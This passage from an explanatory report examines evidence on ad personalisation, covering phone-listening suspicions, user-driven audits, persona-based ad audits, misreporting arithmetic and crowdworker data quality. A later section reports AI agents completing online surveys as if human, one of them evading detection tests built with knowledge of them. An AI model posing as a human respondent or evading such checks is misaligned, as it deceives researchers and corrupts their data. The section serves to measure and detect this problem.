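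They found no app sending out audio, though their method could detect such uploads. They had written a test app that uploaded recordings in many formats, and they recovered all of them except raw, uncompressed audio.

They did find 21 cases of apps sending pictures or video, and classed 12 as leaks because the transfer was unexpected or unencrypted. The delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded users without their knowledge, though it captured its own screen rather than sound from the microphone. It started recording as soon as a user opened it and sent the video to an analytics company called Appsee. The video could include the user's postcode, and Android didn't require permission to record it. GoPuff removed Appsee's software after the researchers reported the problem.

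The search for audio had several gaps:

- An app could turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text. Two voice assistants that the researchers tried did exactly this. They also inspected unusually large transfers for hidden recordings, but a transcript would be too small to stand out.
- They didn't examine what apps do in the background, which is where an app would have to listen if the phone was lying on a dinner table.
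- Random tapping can't get past a login screen, so the researchers missed whatever some apps do after a user signs in.
- They could have missed recordings that an app had disguised or separately encrypted.
- They tested no iPhones.

Advertising companies had also used microphones before. Pan and colleagues cite Silverpush, a company whose software listened for inaudible signals to track what people watched on television, and earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for such signals. Detecting a prearranged tone is much simpler than following a conversation, but it wasn't absurd for users to suspect that advertisers had some use for the microphone.

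The 2018 results make it unlikely that ordinary Android apps were routinely uploading recordings of conversations. They are weaker evidence against apps uploading transcripts, and phones have since become much better at transcribing speech on the device.

### Talking about Rome next to a phone

Another way to test the suspicion is to hold a conversation near a phone and see which ads follow. Esade's *Is your phone listening to you to sell personalized ads?* describes one such study, led by a researcher at Esade, a Spanish university. In ten tests with 27 participants, groups of up to three people talked for ten minutes within a metre of a phone with its microphone on. Prompts in sealed envelopes gave them a topic, such as a trip to Rome or Budapest. Over the next five days, participants took screenshots of any ads related to their topic.

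In every test, at least one ad was about tourism, and in half the tests an ad was for the destination the group had discussed. The researchers concluded that phones listen to conversations and use them to personalise ads.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Esade describes no control. We don't know how many ads for Rome the participants would have seen if they had talked about something else. Travel ads are common, and people asked to look for ads for Rome will notice them. Participants could also have triggered the ads without the microphone, by looking up flights after the conversation or lingering on a friend's holiday photos.

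The test would have been far more informative if the researchers had chosen two destinations for each group, tossed a coin to decide which one to discuss, and recorded ads for both. If phones were listening, the discussed destinations would appear in more ads than the others over many groups. Software should record the ads, and whoever counts them shouldn't know which destination was discussed.

### The company that said it was listening

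Cox Media Group, a US media company, sold a service called "Active Listening". It told customers that the service used AI and conversations captured by smart devices to find likely buyers of particular products. This must have seemed like confirmation to anyone who already suspected that their phone was listening to them.

According to Quartz (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that the service didn't listen to consumers and just resold email lists from data brokers. Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller marketing firms $25,000 each. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the FTC finalised the settlement with Cox in August. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) adds that, in the FTC's view, the companies would have broken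 the law even if the service had worked as advertised.

The case undermines what had looked like direct evidence for the belief, though it concerns only one service. A company that sells advertising can gain from exaggerating what it knows about people, so its sales pitch is poor evidence of what it does. Nobody can test every app and device, so the broader suspicion cannot be ruled out, but neither the tests nor the sales pitch gives good evidence for it.

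### When users investigate together

In a user-driven audit, ordinary users work together to look for harmful behaviour in a system, usually with nobody in charge. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 tweets from four cases. None was about search results or ads, but the participants also had to judge a hidden system by its outputs.

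The cases concerned Twitter's automatic cropping of photos, an art project called ImageNet Roulette that put labels on people's pictures, an app called Portrait AI that turned photos into old-fashioned paintings, and the Apple Card, a credit card. The researchers sorted the tweets by what each contributed:

| Contribution | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
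| **A possible cause or a way to test it** | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| **Evidence, such as an image or personal experience** | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| **Sharing news or bringing in others** | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| **Social or technical background** | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| **An emotional reaction** | 69% | 13% | 8% | Under 1% |

The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and used software, which was 88% accurate, to label the rest. The smallest shares are therefore rough.

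Most participants posted only once, and very few proposed an explanation or a test. Li and colleagues argue that the angry and repetitive tweets still mattered because they attracted journalists, companies and regulators. That seems right, but repeated tweets about the same photo don't add evidence.

The fault in the cropping case was later confirmed. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview kept showing only Madland, even when he flipped the picture.

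Other users then made tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end, the white senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and so much blank space between them that the preview had room for only one. When they swapped the faces, the preview still showed McConnell. This ruled out the simplest alternative, that Twitter always showed the top or bottom of a picture, but not differences in contrast, smiles or glasses. One participant therefore suggested lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's, and another wrote a program to post pairs of faces systematically.

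Twitter acknowledged that its cropping software could treat groups unequally. Prompted by the users' tests, Yee and colleagues later measured disparities by race and gender. Twitter stopped using the software in May 2021. It then released the code and held a competition to find other biases, which revealed several more problems.

Li and colleagues take such cases as evidence that users find problems experts don't think to look for, especially when a system harms a group the experts don't belong to. Twitter's own researchers said after the competition that professional auditors couldn't foresee every problem.

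Relying on users has drawbacks too. One person in the cropping discussion wrote that everyone was "hopelessly probing an algorithm they don't understand". Users also choose what to post, and a striking example is more likely to spread than one in which nothing went wrong. A long thread of examples can therefore show that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to how often the fault occurs.

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson said his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. The case was harder to settle because nobody could apply again as the same person with a different gender, and even an ordinary application might affect the applicant's credit rating.

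New York's financial regulator investigated and, about a year and a half later, found no illegal discrimination against women. It blamed poor management of the card's launch. At least one critic said the regulator's methods fell short of modern auditing standards. Users had reported real differences in credit limits, but the investigation didn't confirm their explanation.

### Comparing the ads shown to invented people

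Anyone could test Twitter's cropping by uploading a picture twice. Ads are more difficult, because a user can't reload a page as someone 30 years older. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that attempts this, called the Privacy Auditing Sandbox. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes a person, and the AI model GPT-4 writes a detailed profile, including a job, a home, a weekly schedule and a browsing history.
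2. The user picks an attribute, such as income, and GPT-4 creates three versions of the person, for example with low, medium and high incomes.
3. The tool visits a website several times as each version. It replaces the user's Google ad profile, location, internet address, browser details and browsing history with invented ones.
4. GPT-4 scores each ad from 0 to 100 according to which end of the scale it seems aimed at, such as poorer or richer people. The user sees the scores on a chart, coloured by persona.

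Fifteen people tried the tool. They noticed that younger personas got more ads for video games and fast food, while older ones got more for healthcare and financial aid. Women's ads were more often for footwear or fitness, and men's for technology. Luxury goods appeared only for richer personas. Chen and colleagues say that participants "validated" their hypotheses.

The participants had no duplicate controls, so they couldn't see how much the ads would differ between two identical young personas. When they ran their own comparisons, 11 of the 15 chose only two or three visits per persona. AdFisher, by contrast, used hundreds of browsers in each group, and only one of its five gender experiments produced a significant difference.

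Some participants also took pink colours or a female model as signs that an ad targeted women. Those details suggest whom the advertiser wanted to reach, but a male persona might have received the same ad.

The researchers ran a stronger test, generating three sets of personas for each of five attributes and sending every persona to five websites, three times each. Ads differed significantly between contrasting personas, such as young and old, but not between similar ones, such as the three young personas. Their chart marks results down to p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. Even so, comparing the two extremes of five attributes in three rounds gives 15 tests, of which chance alone would produce only one or two results at that level, and the paper reports differences for all the contrasting personas.

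This is encouraging, but it is weaker than a test with duplicates. GPT-4 generated the similar personas separately, so they weren't identical. Finding no significant difference between them in a small sample also doesn't show how large the noise is. The comparison used scores for individual ads, and many of those ads can come from one campaign, as happened with the swimming-pool persona.

Even a real difference might not come from the attribute the user chose. Changing a persona's income could also change its job title, and each version had its own browsing history. It isn't clear how much of that history reached advertisers, who usually learn about browsing from cookies and their own records rather than from the browser's history file. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't replace data stored on companies' servers, such as past searches.

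The general result that very different personas get different ads could well hold up under a stricter test. The specific patterns participants noticed, such as fast-food ads for the young and footwear ads for women, are still hypotheses. The tool could help users check them by adding an exact copy of one persona, visiting each page with both at the same moment, and hiding the labels. If users found equally convincing patterns between the two copies, they would have good reason to doubt the original patterns.

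## Why users' reports and recorded evidence disagree

Users' reports and recorded evidence may disagree because they describe different things, in which case both can be right. If they describe the same thing, at least one of them is wrong.

Researchers can tell whether a user's report and an audit conflict by restating both results for the same items, period and definition of personalisation. Suppose a man says Google doesn't personalise his results, and an audit finds that 12 of every 100 links on his pages differ from a control's, after subtracting noise. The two results are compatible if he means that Google ignores his past searches and all 12 differences come from his location, but he is wrong if he means that everyone in the country gets the same page.

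Some figures appear to conflict only because they measure different things. Of the European Commission's two figures on personalised prices, 12% was a share of people and 6% was a share of price comparisons.

Recordings can also measure something other than what researchers want to know. Search companies often treat clicks and reading time as signs of satisfaction. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) examined two weeks of logs from 4 million Bing users. One of their measures counted a click as successful if the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, but a slow reader can stay that long without finding anything useful.

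In the raw search logs that Mehrotra and colleagues studied, older users looked much more satisfied than younger ones. But older users had searched more often for specific websites, and those searches are easier to answer. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared people in similar situations. If a survey had found the two groups about equally satisfied, the raw logs would have seemed to contradict it, but the survey would have been closer to the truth.

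### Judging an ad by how well it fits

Users who can't see the ads other people were shown have to judge whether an ad was personalised by how well it fits them. This works for retargeted ads, such as one showing the exact shoes someone looked at earlier. It works badly for many other ads, because people choose what to read according to their interests, so contextual ads, which are matched to the page, fit them too.

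Suppose a runner sees ten ads for running gear in a week, all beside articles about running. Eight are there because of the articles and two because of her browsing history, but all ten fit her equally well, and nothing on the screen shows her which are which. She would be wrong about eight if she called them all personalised, and would miss two if she called none of them personalised.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about ads on pages unrelated to the person's interests, such as the weather sites that Carrascosa and colleagues used in their audit.

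An ad that fits a user poorly can also mislead them. They will probably think it was not personalised, even if they got it because they are on a customer list the advertiser uploaded or because the platform shows it mostly to women.

### Remembering the striking ads

Memory causes further errors when researchers ask about ads in general. People may remember an ad for something they had just looked at and forget a bank ad they scrolled past.

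Suppose 12 of the 100 ads a woman saw were personalised. She remembers half of the personalised ads and a tenth of the others, so about 6 and 9 ads respectively. Personalised ads then make up about 40% of the ads she remembers. She could judge every remembered ad correctly and still report more than three times the true share.

Those memory rates are illustrative, and the real difference may be smaller. In Lam and colleagues' ad-swapping experiment, participants recognised their own ads about as often as their partner's. This isn't a direct test, because many of their own ads may not have been personalised.

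There is much more evidence on how well people recall their media use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's own estimates with logs, mostly of phone and social media use. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation was 0.38. People who reported more use tended to have more use logged, but their reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the logs (0.38²).

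In a separate set of 49 comparisons, the group's average estimate was within 5% of the logged average in only three. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23, so researchers can't correct such estimates by scaling them all up or down.

Parry and colleagues point out that a mismatch alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. Logging software can miss devices, for instance, or count an app running in the background as active use. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study by Junco in which 49 students reported an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while the software logged 26. The software ran only on their computers, so any time they spent on Facebook on their phones counted as exaggeration. Parry and colleagues still think logs are more reliable than people's estimates, which seems right for time spent on a device.

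These findings apply only partly to personalisation. People experience their own Facebook use directly, but they never see why an ad appeared. If they struggle to estimate their own use, their estimates of how many targeted ads they see are unlikely to be precise. Even someone who remembered every ad could be wrong about why each one appeared. The meta-analysis can't show how often people make this mistake, or in which direction.

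Asking people sooner may reduce memory errors. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, software logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use on the phones of 495 adolescents. Their estimates just after the tracking averaged 1.63 hours, while their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44. Individual errors may have cancelled out in these averages, and social media use during the rest of the year may have differed from use in the tracked period. Asking people about an ad soon after they see it, as Lee and colleagues did, gives them less time to forget it but no more information about why it was shown to them.

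### Beliefs from the news

People learn about personalisation from news stories, friends and companies' own marketing, as well as from what they see on their screens. Such stories may be one reason people think their phones are listening to them, although Segijn and colleagues found only a correlation between the two.

Accurate news can also lead users to give wrong answers about particular items. A newspaper may correctly report that Google uses people's past searches. A reader who then gets different results from a colleague can't tell whether past searches are the reason, and may blame them when the cause is the time or place of the search.

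Researchers can have the same effect as the news if they tell participants that every ad is targeted, as Lee and colleagues did.

### The arithmetic of misreporting

A simple formula gives the combined effect of missed personalisation and false alarms. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the share of items that are personalised.
- *h* is the share of personalised items that users spot.
- *f* is the share of other items that users wrongly flag as personalised.

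The share that users report, *r*, is then:

*r* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 12% of 1,000 items are personalised (*p*), and users flag as personalised 40% of those items (*h*) and 20% of the rest (*f*). They correctly flag 48 of the 120 personalised items and wrongly flag 176 of the other 880. In total they flag 224 items, or 22.4%, nearly twice the true share. Only about 21% of the flagged items are personalised.

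Users in this example are twice as likely to flag a personalised item as an ordinary one, so they can partly tell the two apart. Most of their flags are still wrong because ordinary items far outnumber personalised ones.

The 40% figure is plausible, given that 29% of shoppers in the European Commission's experiment recognised personalised ranking when disclosure was weakest. A realistic value for *f* is harder to choose, because researchers rarely ask people about items known not to be personalised.

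That gap makes it very difficult to work backwards from a survey. Solving the formula for *p* gives:

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

Suppose a survey finds that *r* is 22.4%, and the researchers somehow know that *h* is 40%. Their estimate of *p* still depends heavily on what they assume about *f*:

| Assumed false-alarm rate (*f*) | Estimated share personalised (*p*) |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 41% |
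| **15%** | 30% |
| **20%** | 12% |
| **22.4%** | 0% |
| **25%** | Below zero, which is impossible |

Being wrong about *f* by five points is enough to turn 12% into 30%.

Trends are just as hard to read. If the true share doubled from 12% to 24%, the reported share would rise only from 22.4% to 24.8%, which is less than the usual margin of error of about three points in a survey of 1,000 people. But if a news story made people more suspicious and raised *f* from 20% to 25%, the reported share would rise to 26.8% even if the true share stayed at 12%. A researcher could easily mistake that rise for an increase in personalisation.

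If *h* and *f* were equal, people's answers would contain no information about which items were personalised. This could be why Zeng and colleagues detected no link between perceived targeting and bids, though bids are also a poor guide to targeting.

The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but both vary. Most people would recognise an ad containing their partner's name as personalised, but hardly anyone would notice that a platform was showing a job ad mainly to women. Researchers therefore can't safely use a value of *h* from one kind of personalisation for another.

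### What audits miss

Audits also miss some targeted ads and flag some untargeted ones. In line with its simulations, eyeWnder can be assumed to have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If 12% of ads were targeted, it would flag about 10% of all ads, and about 83% of those flagged would be targeted. It might do worse on real ads, but its low false-alarm rate gives it a large advantage over the users in the example.

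Audits are more likely to go wrong by missing personalisation, especially when their accounts have no real history. Auditors can use a synthetic account to read articles about running for a month, but if they haven't given its email address to a shoe shop, the account won't be on the customer list that the shop uploads to Facebook. It also usually has no purchase records for a data broker to sell, and no years of email, photos and payments for AI Mode to draw on.

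An audit with synthetic accounts detects almost no personalisation based on this kind of information, however carefully it controls for noise. A finding of no difference shows only that the signals the audit tested had no detectable effect. A user who says "they have my email address from when I bought the shoes" could be right about something the audit had no way to detect.

A standard test browser may also lack software that real people use, such as ad blockers. Bertmar and colleagues found a more personalised mix of ads getting past most ad blockers, and auditors who use only browsers without extensions will miss it.

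Real people's accounts solve much of this problem, but then the results depend on who is willing to share them.

### Who signs up

Researchers can't assume that crowdworkers who match the general population on a few traits also share its attitudes. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one, both from 2024. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, but its attitudes to AI differed substantially. Attitudes to targeted ads might differ less, or more.

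Fewer people take part when a study asks them to install software. In Junco's Facebook study, 17% of the students who got the first survey completed it, and fewer than half of those agreed to install the tracking program, or less than 9% of all the students who got the survey. In the ad-swapping experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people who completed the screening survey signed up.

People who refuse to take part probably include many of those who most dislike being tracked. They may also be the ones who delete cookies and turn off ad personalisation. If so, leaving them out makes the sample look more relaxed about tracking than users in general, and also changes the mix of ads the researchers record.

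Excluding people who use ad blockers has a similar effect, though Zeng and colleagues did so because they needed ads to record.

Researchers can no longer repeat the older studies with the same pool of workers. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). If someone repeats the search audit by Hannák and colleagues on Prolific and gets a different result, the difference may come from changes to Google or from having different participants.

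### Careless and dishonest answers

Some respondents don't read the questions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online survey data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform.

Random answers distort survey results most when the true figure is very low. Suppose 2% of people have had a particular experience, and 8% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random. Careful respondents who answer "yes" make up 1.84% of the sample (2% of 92%), and careless ones make up 4% (half of the 8%). The survey result is therefore almost 6%, nearly three times the true figure. This particularly affects surveys about rare events, such as being charged a personalised price.

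Other respondents lie about who they are. Leib Litman and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor answers. When asked to name pictured objects, 96% used Indian English words, such as "brinjal" for eggplant, although American studies are normally meant for people in the United States. They also said "yes" more often than "no", which would raise the false-alarm rate in a study of personalisation. Litman has a stake in the subject because he cofounded CloudResearch, a competing recruitment company, but his team also confirmed in video interviews that problem respondents were real people.

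Even careful workers make systematic errors. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues report in *The crowd is made of people* that the ratings given by Bing's search-result judges varied with fatigue, the time of day and what the judges had seen before, and that some judges favoured items on the left. Researchers who show people two results pages side by side therefore need to randomise which page goes on the left.

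### Answers written by AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warned about AI-generated answers after building an AI agent that completed surveys and passed standard quality checks. The study showed that such answers can pass these checks, but not that they are common.

Estimates of how common it is for AI to be used to answer surveys vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get a chatbot's help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human involvement, which is much harder to achieve. The distinction is useful even though one of the paper's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

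In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked mainly for survey respondents who got help from chatbots. In July and August 2025, they recorded the typing and pasting of 250 people answering a survey about drones and privacy. They could not confirm who had used AI, so they inferred it from signs such as pasted text.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents answering online surveys. They also gave the tests to 211 people in person to measure how often humans failed. Many of the tests were useless because humans failed them too often or AI agents passed them. The researchers kept the five best and flagged anyone who failed at least one.

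A third study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and used an automated check for agents.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xu and Malkin** | Suspected AI help with a written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Failing at least one of five tests | 6% | 41% |
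| ***AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality*** | Flagged by an automated check | 1% or less | 11% to 16% |

The levels differ between studies, but Mechanical Turk did far worse than Prolific in all of them. Prolific funded the third study and built the study's detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool correctly classified all 249 test surveys, but Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check it. The study concluded that the flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of modern AI, and that differences in quality between human respondents were a much bigger problem.

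In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 2.4% of the people tested in person failed, which provides a measured false-alarm rate for the misreporting formula. If the tests catch every agent, as they did for commercial agents with simple instructions, agents made up (6 − 2.4)/(100 − 2.4), or about 4%, of the Prolific sample and, by the same calculation, about 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample. Both figures may be too high, because some people at home could have failed by pasting text or looking up answers. They could be too low if some agents escaped detection. One agent built with full knowledge of the tests did escape, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1.

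*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some answers were clearly from AI, but the figure is hard to interpret because people also copy text for other reasons.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated ones. The sign they mentioned most often was an AI-like writing style. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people identified AI-written text only slightly better than chance. Users face a similar problem when they judge whether an ad was personalised by how well it fits them.

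AI-generated answers can change a study's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person result.

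Studies of what people understand are especially vulnerable to participants using chatbots to answer. In a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues, only 4% of participants correctly explained Twitter's term for targeting from uploaded lists. A chatbot could probably explain it easily, so if many participants in a repeat of the study used one, public understanding of advertising would seem to have improved greatly. Rilla and colleagues add that AI answers vary less than human ones, so a study might also find more agreement than exists.

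Wei et al. and Farke et al. collected participants' answers before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have affected those answers. Segijn et al. ran their survey in spring 2023, when chatbots were already available.

### Which of these problems affect audits

When an audit uses crowdworkers' accounts, software usually runs the searches or records the ads, so a bored worker or a chatbot can't easily distort the recordings. But some of the other problems affect these audits as much as they affect surveys.

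| Problem | Effect on a perception study | Effect on an audit using crowdworkers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowdworkers aren't typical** | Untypical opinions and knowledge | Untypical account histories |
| **Privacy-minded people won't install software** | None, unless the study needs software | Fewer accounts with tracking restricted |
| **Researchers exclude ad-blocker users** | Fewer people who dislike ads | No record of the ads that get past blockers |
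| **Respondents are careless** | Wrong answers | Little, unless workers select the items |
| **People use someone else's account** | Answers from the wrong population | Possibly the wrong location and history |
| **AI writes the answers** | Opinions that nobody holds | None on the recorded pages |

Careless workers can still harm an audit if they choose what goes into it. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues asked participants to copy the link from the first suitable ad on each page, and someone in a hurry might copy the link from a more convenient ad instead.

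The trade in worker accounts could distort audit results more. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Someone in India who uses a bought ID to join an American audit may be signed in to their own Google account, with its Indian addresses and searches. Location was the main cause of differences in the search audits, so a few such workers could noticeably raise the measured personalisation.

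Sending all the searches through one American server might not prevent this, because Google still showed workers their local shops when Hannák and colleagues did so. The differences would be real personalisation, but they wouldn't be representative of what American users get. Auditors can check for such cases by comparing the places on a worker's results pages with where the worker claims to live.

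If a worker lets an AI agent complete surveys in their usual browser, the agent's searches and page visits may also become part of the history that Google and advertisers see. None of the studies of AI answers measured how often this happens.

Researchers who compare beliefs with recorded pages need both to come from the same person. If the page is recorded from a worker's account but a chatbot answers the questions about beliefs, the comparison tests how well the chatbot guesses.
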